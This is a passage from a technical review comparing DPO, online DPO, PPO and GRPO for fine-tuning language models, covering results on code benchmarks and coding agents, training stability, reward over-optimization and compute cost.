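Iterative DPO lowered every score at every model size. PPO did not improve on supervised fine-tuning at 7B, but it helped the larger models, and at 34B it more than doubled the score on competition problems. PPO may help larger models more because they write more programs that pass, which gives it more successes to learn from, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

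On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, Xu and colleagues had the 34B model write 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them with the public tests in the problem statement, and ran ten on the hidden tests. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 22.4% after PPO. The best earlier result they cite was 16.4%, from the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. The model trained with offline DPO solved none, and after one pass over the data it was writing many meaningless snippets of code.

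### Where the DPO pairs came from

For the APPS runs, the base model wrote five programs per problem, and Xu and colleagues used tests to label each one correct or wrong. If none passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. This must have happened often, because on the test set the fine-tuned 34B model had no correct program among five for about 90% of interview problems and 96% of competition problems. The rate may have been lower on the training problems, but many of the pairs for harder problems probably consisted of a solution from the dataset and one of the model's own wrong programs.

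The two programs in such a pair differ in style and layout as well as in correctness, so DPO can widen the margin simply by making the model's usual way of writing code less likely. The pair provides little signal about where that probability should go. Xu and colleagues' theoretical counterexample relies on the same weakness. On CodeContests, offline DPO used dataset programs for both responses and performed worst of the methods compared.

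Other results also suggest that the source of the programs matters. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-Coder performed worse after DPO than before it when the preference pairs came from a different model, CodeQwen1.5. Xu and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they varied the reference model on APPS. DPO reached an average pass@5 of 12.8% with a fine-tuned 13B model, which was closer to the preference data, but only 0.24% with the pretrained version. PPO, which trains on its own samples, fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

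DPO and PPO also differed in how many responses they trained on and how old those responses were. The description of the APPS runs mentions sampling only from the base model, which would make this "iterative" DPO close to offline DPO. PPO kept sampling during 16 passes over the problems. If 2% of the programs a model writes for a problem are correct, five samples include a correct one about 10% of the time and 16 samples about 28% of the time, even if the policy does not improve. These runs are strong evidence against one way of building DPO pairs, but they provide little evidence about online DPO.

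### How much PPO owed to tuning

The tuning that hardly changed PPO's dialogue score made a large difference to its results on code. The next table shows the 34B runs, starting with the basic version, which uses a batch size of 64, and adding the three changes one at a time. The last column shows the percentage of CodeContests problems for which at least one of 1,000 programs was correct.

| Training | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
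|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| With normalized advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Also with large batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| Also with a moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

Iterative DPO scored 34.2, 9.3 and 3.7 on APPS, and basic PPO did much worse. A team that tested only basic PPO would have reported that DPO beats PPO on code.

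Xu and colleagues say large batches helped most, but in every column of their table, advantage normalization helped more. This method rescales the advantages in a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Batch size probably matters because successes are rare. If 2% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains 1.3 successes on average and none 27% of the time. Without any successes, the advantages reflect only KL penalties and the value function's errors, and normalization scales this noise up to a standard deviation of 1. Xu and colleagues' default batch of 512 would contain about ten successes on average, and almost always at least one.

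The paper also tuned DPO, trying several batch sizes and reporting the best, and for the 13B model it varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 as well. DPO's average pass@5 stayed between 12.0% and 12.6%, against 15.1% for PPO. Weighting the difficulty levels to reproduce these published averages gives about 12.7% for the supervised model, so DPO's best result was roughly the same as the score before DPO training.

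The search did not cover how the preference pairs were built, which was the more likely problem. Xu and colleagues report no runs on code with more samples per problem, without the dataset solutions, or with frequent resampling. They also stopped DPO after one pass because performance had deteriorated, but used a validation set to choose the best PPO checkpoint. They therefore addressed PPO's main weaknesses on code but not DPO's.

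### DPO on a model's own programs

In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write tests for each programming question, then had the policy write 20 or 50 programs. They drew chosen responses from the programs that passed every test and rejected responses from those that failed at least one. If no program passed, they dropped the question instead of importing a solution. They also dropped programs with syntax errors, because they were interested in whether code worked correctly.

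DPO on these pairs raised the average scores of five of six models by 1.2 to 3.1 points and lowered the sixth's by 0.2. The average covers HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, and their stricter versions. The gains are small and the tasks are much easier than contest problems, but the results show that DPO does not generally damage code models. Zhang and colleagues write that online training helped further, particularly on difficult benchmarks, but their baselines did not include PPO or GRPO.

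Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, compared offline DPO with policy-gradient methods. They trained Qwen-2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B to write code that was both correct and fast. DPO learned from pairs of programs sampled before training. Some pairs set a correct program against a wrong one, and others set a faster correct program against a slower one. GRPO and RLOO sampled new programs during training and received a higher reward for faster correct ones. EvalPerf and Mercury are benchmarks of efficient code, and Mercury has the harder problems. Higher is better in every column.

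| Training | EvalPerf, correct (%) | EvalPerf, speed score | Mercury, correct (%) | Mercury, speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 74.8 |
| Offline DPO, half of pairs for speed | 81.9 | 87.6 | 85.5 | 72.2 |
| Offline DPO, correctness pairs only | 87.2 | 84.6 | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| GRPO | 81.4 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 79.2 |
| RLOO | 82.5 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 76.0 |

Offline DPO trained only on correctness pairs produced correct code more often than GRPO on EvalPerf and almost as often on Mercury. The comparison somewhat favors DPO, since GRPO was also optimizing for speed. Still, the result differs greatly from DPO's collapse on CodeContests, even though the training responses were fixed in both cases.

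On Mercury's speed score, DPO fell below even the untrained model, while both online methods improved on that model. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the initial samples. When a model rarely solves a hard problem, its few correct programs tend to be slow, brute-force ones, so DPO has no fast program to use as the preferred response. A policy that keeps sampling can find faster programs as it improves. Online DPO would share this advantage because it also trains on fresh responses. Feng and colleagues' final method used DPO and then RLOO, which raised correctness to 84.3% and 90.8%.

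*SWE-Dev* (2025) compared offline DPO with PPO on longer software tasks that involve adding features to existing code. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,000 examples. PPO raised single-attempt success from 25.7% to 28.3% on easy tasks and from 6.7% to 12.3% on hard ones, while DPO reached 25.9% and 10.4%. With three attempts per task, DPO was slightly ahead on the hard tasks, at 14.7% against 14.3%. The training settings were far from equal, because DPO updated only a small set of added weights in batches of 8, while PPO used batches of 256. Supervised fine-tuning on more data beat both, with 36.9% on easy tasks and 18.9% on hard ones. The result concerns only offline DPO, as does the coding lead that Ivison and colleagues measured for PPO.

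### Coding agents

There seems to be no published test comparing online or semi-online DPO with PPO or GRPO on single-turn code generation. One reason may be that many developers still regard DPO as offline by definition. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rules out DPO as offline and chooses GRPO, because the rewards come from running new programs during training. Online DPO could have used the same measurements to rank pairs of programs.

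The closest later comparison involves agents that write code over many steps. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in digital applications, an agent writes Python, runs it, reads the result and continues. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on this benchmark with several methods. One was DMPO, a version of DPO for multi-turn tasks, which learned from the policy's own attempts. Another was LOOP, a variant of PPO that computes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task instead of using a value function. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

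| Training | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy DMPO | 59.0 | 36.3 |
| GRPO, range across versions | 58.0–59.0 | 39.5–42.7 |
| PPO with a value function | 50.8 | 26.4 |
| LOOP | 71.3 | 45.7 |

DMPO matched GRPO on the normal tasks and trailed it by 3 to 6 points on the challenge tasks. DMPO beat PPO with a value function by 8 and 10 points. LOOP, a policy-gradient method, performed best, leading DMPO by 12 and 9 points. But LOOP also led GRPO by at least 12 points on the normal tasks, so implementation choices among policy-gradient methods mattered more there than the choice between GRPO and DMPO.

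The smaller gap on challenge tasks is hard to interpret because DMPO used two attempts per task, while the reinforcement learning methods used six. At a success rate of 10%, six attempts are more than twice as likely as two to include both a success and a failure. The paper also reports repeated training runs only for the reinforcement learning methods, so DMPO's score could be unusually high or low by chance.

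PPO came last among these methods but first in Xu and colleagues' results. Its last place here fits the finding from mathematics that ordinary value functions predict poorly partway through a solution, and suggests that the problem persists on longer tasks.

These scores are no longer the best on AppWorld. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports 86.9% on normal tasks and 67.6% on challenge tasks for Qwen3-14B, a smaller but newer model trained with reinforcement learning on final outcomes alone. DPO nearly matched GRPO at 59%, but this does not show that it could do so at these higher scores. Other recent coding agents have also used relatives of GRPO, including DAPO in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and GRPO++ in *SWE-World* (2026).

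### When almost every program fails

The tie in mathematics may not carry over to hard coding problems, mainly because correct programs are rare. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of eight programs includes a correct one about 8% of the time, and GRPO and online DPO both skip groups without one. When one program passes, GRPO contrasts it with all seven failures, while online DPO does so only if it averages its loss over all seven pairs.

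PPO also trains on problems with no correct program. An accurate value function would predict almost no reward for them, so the updates would be near zero. An inaccurate one adds noise to the updates, which may be part of why basic PPO made the 34B model worse on APPS.

In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026), the reward starts from the fraction of tests that a program passes. This partial credit can let GRPO learn from a group with no fully correct program. DPO can rank programs by the same fraction but, as with reward-model scores, ignores the size of the difference. Suppose four programs pass 0, 0, 1 and 9 of ten tests, and four others pass 0, 0, 0 and 1. If DPO trains on the best and worst program in each group, it gives both pairs the same weight at equal margins. GRPO without division by the standard deviation, as in this paper, gives the best program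 an advantage of 0.65 in the first group and 0.075 in the second. In standard GRPO, both values become about 1.7. Passing one test in ten may be luck, so a DPO developer would do well to require a minimum gap between the pass rates of the two programs in a pair.

The tests can also be wrong. *CodeContests+* (2025) found that better test cases improved the results of reinforcement learning on code, which suggests that test feedback is less reliable than Xu and colleagues implied when they called it nearly perfect. Weak tests would give both DPO and GRPO faulty feedback if both used them in training.

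Another difficulty, for GRPO as well as DPO, is that a correct program and a wrong one are often nearly identical. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) points out that DPO then penalizes correct code that follows the error in the wrong program. The gradients of lines shared by both programs cancel before the error but not exactly after it, because the shared lines then follow different code.

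DPO may have an advantage when correct programs are rare. It tolerates old samples well, so a developer could store each correct program and pair it with new failures for some time. The stored program would come from an earlier version of the policy, so it should resemble the policy's current output far more than the dataset solutions in Xu and colleagues' pairs did. How long such a program stays useful on hard coding problems is an open question.

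## Stability, over-optimization and computing cost

Two training methods can reach the same best score but differ in how often their runs fail, how far they move the policy from its starting point and how much computing they use. If a quarter of a method's runs diverge, a developer needs 1.33 attempts on average to get one that works, and a table of best checkpoints doesn't show the extra computing. Lanchantin and colleagues selected the best checkpoint from each run, so the near-ties between online DPO and GRPO in their study are poor evidence about reliability. They describe the failures they encountered but don't report how many there were.

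### Sudden divergence and the optimizer

The sudden divergence of DPO runs in the Meta study became rarer when the group raised epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer. Adam changes each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the parameter's gradient and $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. When gradients become small, $\sqrt v$ shrinks along with $m$, so the step stays about as large as before. Near a flat part of the loss, where the gradient is mostly noise, Adam can therefore keep taking large steps in arbitrary directions. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this as the likely cause of the collapses.

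The mathematics runs used $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ and limited the gradient norm to 1. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that limit allows a root-mean-square gradient of about $1.1\times10^{-5}$ per parameter. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the value in the chat runs, a parameter with a steady gradient of that size moves by almost the full learning rate, and one with a gradient a hundred times smaller still moves by about 92% of it. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, the two parameters move by only about 10% and 0.1% of the learning rate. These smaller steps slow convergence, which a developer can offset with a higher learning rate or a looser gradient limit.

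A large epsilon also makes Adam's step size depend more on the scale of the loss. At $10^{-8}$, multiplying a loss by ten hardly changes the steps, but at $10^{-4}$ it can make them several times larger. DPO and GRPO used the same epsilon and learning rate on mathematics although their gradients differ in size, so their effective step sizes may have differed. The small epsilon in the chat runs may also help explain why updating the generator only every 100 steps failed there but worked in mathematics.

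GRPO was also unstable in some settings. The Meta group stopped dividing by response length because that version was less stable in its runs. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task, with errors rising during training. Those models were trained from scratch and reused each batch several times, which are harsher conditions than the Meta study's single update per batch.

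### Updating the reference model

In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, online DPO was more likely to collapse to very short solutions if the reference model stayed fixed, especially if they also sped up training. Validation reward fell as the solutions shrank. At the start of training, solution lengths formed a very short and a very long cluster, and the model's shorter solutions were correct more often than its longer ones. A policy can therefore gain reward at first by moving towards the short cluster, but the collapsed runs moved too far in that direction. In the stable runs, solutions gradually became longer.

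Lanchantin and colleagues suspect the two clusters are the cause, but the imbalance in DPO's weights between long and short solutions may also have contributed. If the policy's log-ratios to the reference model average 0.05 per token, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ gives a pair of 600- and 300-token solutions a weight of 0.082 when the shorter one is correct and 0.018 when the longer one is. With a fixed reference model, this imbalance can grow as the policy drifts. GRPO has no such imbalance, and its main run trained well with a fixed reference model.

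In the mathematics runs, online DPO's reference model changed at every step. If it received the new weights before each update, every log-ratio margin was 0 when the trainer computed the loss. DPO then weighted all pairs equally, and $\beta$ no longer held the policy near its starting point. In that case, the tie with GRPO does not test how DPO's weight on a pair falls as its margin grows. The chat runs did test this, because they kept the reference model fixed.

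Results differ on how often to update the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues cite earlier work on chat-type tasks in which semi-online DPO outperformed fully online DPO when the reference model was updated more often. But in the *Humanline* mathematics runs, updating the reference model at every step made GRPO's reward collapse. Those runs learned from older samples and also limited each token's probability ratio to the reference model, so the two results need not conflict. They suggest that the update interval needs tuning for each task.

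### Longer answers and less variety

In chat, the reward model's length bias pushed responses in the opposite direction. For simplicity, Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by length-normalized reward. This changes which policy the developer keeps, but the policy still learns from the biased scores. They also mention using a reward model with less length bias and adding a length penalty to the loss, both of which would change the training itself.

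Both losses also made the policy's outputs on mathematics less varied. The researchers measured this with the entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, averaged over the tokens in sampled solutions. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. Entropy fell substantially in the iterative, semi-online and online runs regardless of algorithm, even where solution length stayed stable. When entropy is low, the eight solutions to a problem tend to be similar, so fewer problems have the mix of correct and wrong solutions that both methods need.

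Offline DPO showed no such fall in entropy, but the measurement could not have detected one because it used the sampled solutions, which in the offline runs came from the starting model. The chat runs lost less entropy, perhaps because reward-model scores improve gradually and are rarely tied across a whole group.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried to keep entropy from falling in DPO by rewarding it. They tested four strengths, from 0.0001 to 0.0005, and concluded that keeping entropy stable throughout online training is difficult. PPO often includes a similar bonus, as Lian notes, while GRPO does not and can also suffer entropy collapse. The Meta study gives no reason to prefer GRPO to online DPO for entropy stability.

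### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, but it can do this while making both less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but not if it moves to bad ones.

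They showed both outcomes with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of that probability moved to variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. In a larger test, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

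The cause lies in how a language model computes probabilities. It turns the prompt into a vector and scores each token $z$ by the product of that vector with the token's own vector $W_z$. If training changes only the prompt's vector, one small DPO step changes a token's log-probability in proportion to

$$\big\langle W_z-\bar W,\;W_{+}-W_{-}\big\rangle,$$

where $W_+$ and $W_-$ belong to the chosen and rejected tokens and $\bar W$ is the average token vector, weighted by probability. Suppose the vectors are single numbers for strength of negation, with 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" gives a difference of −1, so training pushes the model away from negation in general. "Yes" gains the most. Once it has gained enough to bring the average below 1, "No" starts to lose probability, although it keeps gaining on "Never".

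Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score for whole responses. Let $H_+$ and $H_-$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The score is $\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\lVert H_+\rVert^2$, and higher values predict more displacement. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses.

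Displacement doesn't happen in every run. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses fell when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a set of chat preferences. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback, the chosen likelihood rose and the rejected one fell. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to the more distinct responses in UltraFeedback, which come from models of different ability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both likelihoods also fell on test data.

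### Whether fresh samples reduce displacement

Pushing down an unlikely response can shift probability toward the response that is already most likely, an effect that fresh sampling should weaken. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.099 and 0.001, with a separately adjustable score for each. One gradient step of size 1 against the last response lowers its probability to about 0.0002. It also raises the first to 0.68 and lowers the second to 0.25, because the step raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. The same step against the first response instead lowers it to 0.44, while the second rises to 0.44 and the third to 0.12. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces this "squeezing effect" to updates against rejected responses, and proposes an optimizer that penalizes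 sharp curvature in the loss.

Stored rejected responses can be very unlikely under the policy, whereas responses the policy has just written usually are not. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this difference to explain why on-policy DPO often outperforms off-policy DPO. For stored data, it proposes training the model to make the rejected responses more likely before applying DPO, so that the probabilities of other responses fall more slowly.

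Fresh pairs could also make displacement worse. Two samples from one policy are often more alike than responses from two different models, and in Razin and colleagues' analysis, similarity drives displacement. They state that their theory and experiments cover both on-policy and off-policy pairs. Online training's main protection may therefore come later, once the policy samples the bad responses and a competent scorer rejects them.

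The stable log-probabilities of chosen solutions in Meta's mathematics runs are encouraging but weaker evidence than they look, because each new batch contains responses that are already likely under the current policy. The log-ratio to a fixed reference model, averaged over all the responses a policy generates, equals $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, which is never negative. A stricter test would be to save some early pairs and track their probabilities through the whole run. The test should include GRPO, which also lowers the probability of wrong responses and could displace probability in the same way.

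### Over-optimization at equal KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies against an imperfect reward model and evaluated them with a separate "gold" model that stood in for human raters. As training continued, the imperfect model's score could keep rising after the gold score began to fall. Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid this problem.

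*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries. It tested three losses on preference pairs, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data.

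A formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning described the curves well. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the win rate follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. If $a/b$ were 3, the peak would be at a KL divergence of about 55. The formula's error was about half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fit the data about as well as the formula, so the formula's fit does not show that DPO and reinforcement learning fail for the same reason.

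Small models over-optimized sooner, and IPO, which has a fixed target margin, over-optimized less than DPO. A length penalty did not solve the problem. A fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses did not reliably signal over-optimization, because win rates at first improved as that likelihood fell. Rafailov and colleagues expect such a fall if the reference model has learned to imitate the chosen responses, since any move away from that model then makes those responses less likely on average.

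*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that offline DPO outperformed PPO in a test where PPO severely exploited its reward model. The paper attributes DPO's own over-optimization to overfitting its dataset. Online DPO should overfit stored pairs less, but if it uses a reward model, it could exploit that model as PPO did.

In the Meta study, a model trained with online DPO on mathematics seemed to lose much of that skill after further training on chat alone with the reward model. Its MATH500 score fell from 58.7% to 33.3%, while a run that mixed both kinds of prompt reached 57.3%. The study ran this test only with online DPO, so GRPO might have lost as much.

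A fair comparison would plot quality against KL divergence for online DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same scorer for all three. No published study appears to do this over a wide range of settings. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested offline DPO on a simple task, writing text with positive sentiment. It reached higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO used the true reward. The closest evidence on online DPO comes from Noukhovitch and colleagues. Once the training samples were up to three updates old, their small summarization model had a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence with online DPO than with PPO.

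Tajwar and colleagues compared on-policy DPO with PPO on artificial tasks where the true reward depended only on response length. DPO learned faster and reached a better result when good responses were rare under the starting model, but the two methods performed equally well when good responses were already common. They caution that DPO will not always outperform PPO. For the Meta chat models, Lanchantin and colleagues report scores but no KL divergences. Since the two losses used different values of $\beta$, the policies may have drifted by quite different amounts even though their scores were similar.

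### What one training step costs

PPO needs more memory than online DPO or GRPO because it also trains a value function. A common mixed-precision setup uses about 16 bytes for each trained parameter, which covers weights, gradients and Adam's averages, and 2 bytes for each frozen parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 128 GB for the policy and 16 GB each for the reference model, the reward model and the generator's copy of the policy. Before counting the memory for processing responses, online DPO and GRPO each need about 176 GB, and PPO with a value function of the same size needs about 304 GB. Using a verifier removes the need for a reward model, and GRPO without a KL penalty also needs no reference model. Online DPO doesn't need a separate reference model either if it resets the reference to the current policy at every step.

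Generating responses also takes compute. Suppose both methods sample eight responses of 1,000 tokens to one prompt. DPO trains on the best and the worst, while GRPO trains on all eight. A model with $N$ parameters needs roughly $2N$ arithmetic operations to process a token and $6N$ to process it and compute its gradient. The table gives operations in units of $1{,}000N$ and excludes the prompt and the scorer.

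| Step | DPO on one pair from eight | GRPO on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Generate eight responses | 16 | 16 |
| Compute reference-model probabilities | 4 | 16 |
| Compute the loss and its gradient | 12 | 48 |
| Total | 32 | 80 |

DPO and GRPO need the same compute for generation and scoring, because DPO has to score all eight responses to find the best and worst. GRPO's update takes four times as much compute because it trains on all eight responses rather than two. DPO would lose this saving if it used every pair. GRPO could also train on only two of its eight responses, as in the *Humanline* experiments.

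Lanchantin and colleagues add that DPO's smaller batch saves memory in the update. That saving is less certain because GRPO computes every advantage before the update starts, so it can process one response at a time and add up the gradients, whereas DPO's weight depends on both responses in a pair.

Operation counts also predict elapsed time poorly, because a model generates tokens one after another and uses its processors less efficiently than in training. If generation takes 60 seconds and GRPO's training pass takes 40, DPO's pass would take about 10, so a full step would fall from 100 seconds to 70. If generation and training run in parallel, both methods need about 60 seconds per step, because generation takes longer than training. DPO's shorter training pass then saves time only if the developer moves processors from training to generation. Meta used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation,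 so such a shift could matter.

Training also slows down when one long answer holds up a whole synchronous batch, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO has to wait for every answer in a group. Online DPO also has to wait for every answer if it trains on the best and worst of eight. With a verifier, it could stop once it had one correct and one wrong answer, but this would favor short answers, which finish first. Semi-online DPO can generate the answers for a whole interval in parallel, so it waits for the slowest one once per interval instead of once per step.

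### Measured and expected savings

Lanchantin and colleagues expect semi-online DPO to run faster but give no timings, and they note that the gain depends on the software. Noukhovitch and colleagues ran generation and training in parallel and report faster training. Running them in parallel doesn't always require old samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) reports substantially higher throughput with strictly on-policy data, partly by processing the shared prompt once for several responses. GRPO should benefit more from this sharing than DPO on a single pair.

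Other measured savings come from comparisons of methods that differ in several ways. Wu and colleagues saved time by using groups of two, but they also sampled far fewer responses. In the logical-reasoning study, the DPO runs were shorter than the GRPO runs but used a different training procedure. Tajwar and colleagues report a better trade-off between quality and elapsed time for on-policy contrastive losses than for reinforcement learning, mostly on small or artificial tasks. There is still no timed comparison of online DPO and GRPO with the same samples, hardware and target score.

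### What developers have adopted

According to Lanchantin and colleagues, developers widely adopted offline DPO after 2023 because it was simple and worked well on some tasks. GRPO became the common choice for online training after DeepSeek used it for its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes GRPO and RLOO as increasingly popular because they avoid the overhead and instability of training a value function. The recent coding agents that use DAPO and GRPO++ follow the same trend.

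That reason favors GRPO over PPO, but online DPO has no value function either. Adoption is also weak evidence of quality. DeepSeek-R1's success depended on its base model, data and verifiers as well, and teams that copy a successful recipe rarely repeat the full run with another loss. Developers also choose GRPO out of habit and because its widespread use gives them tested code to start from.
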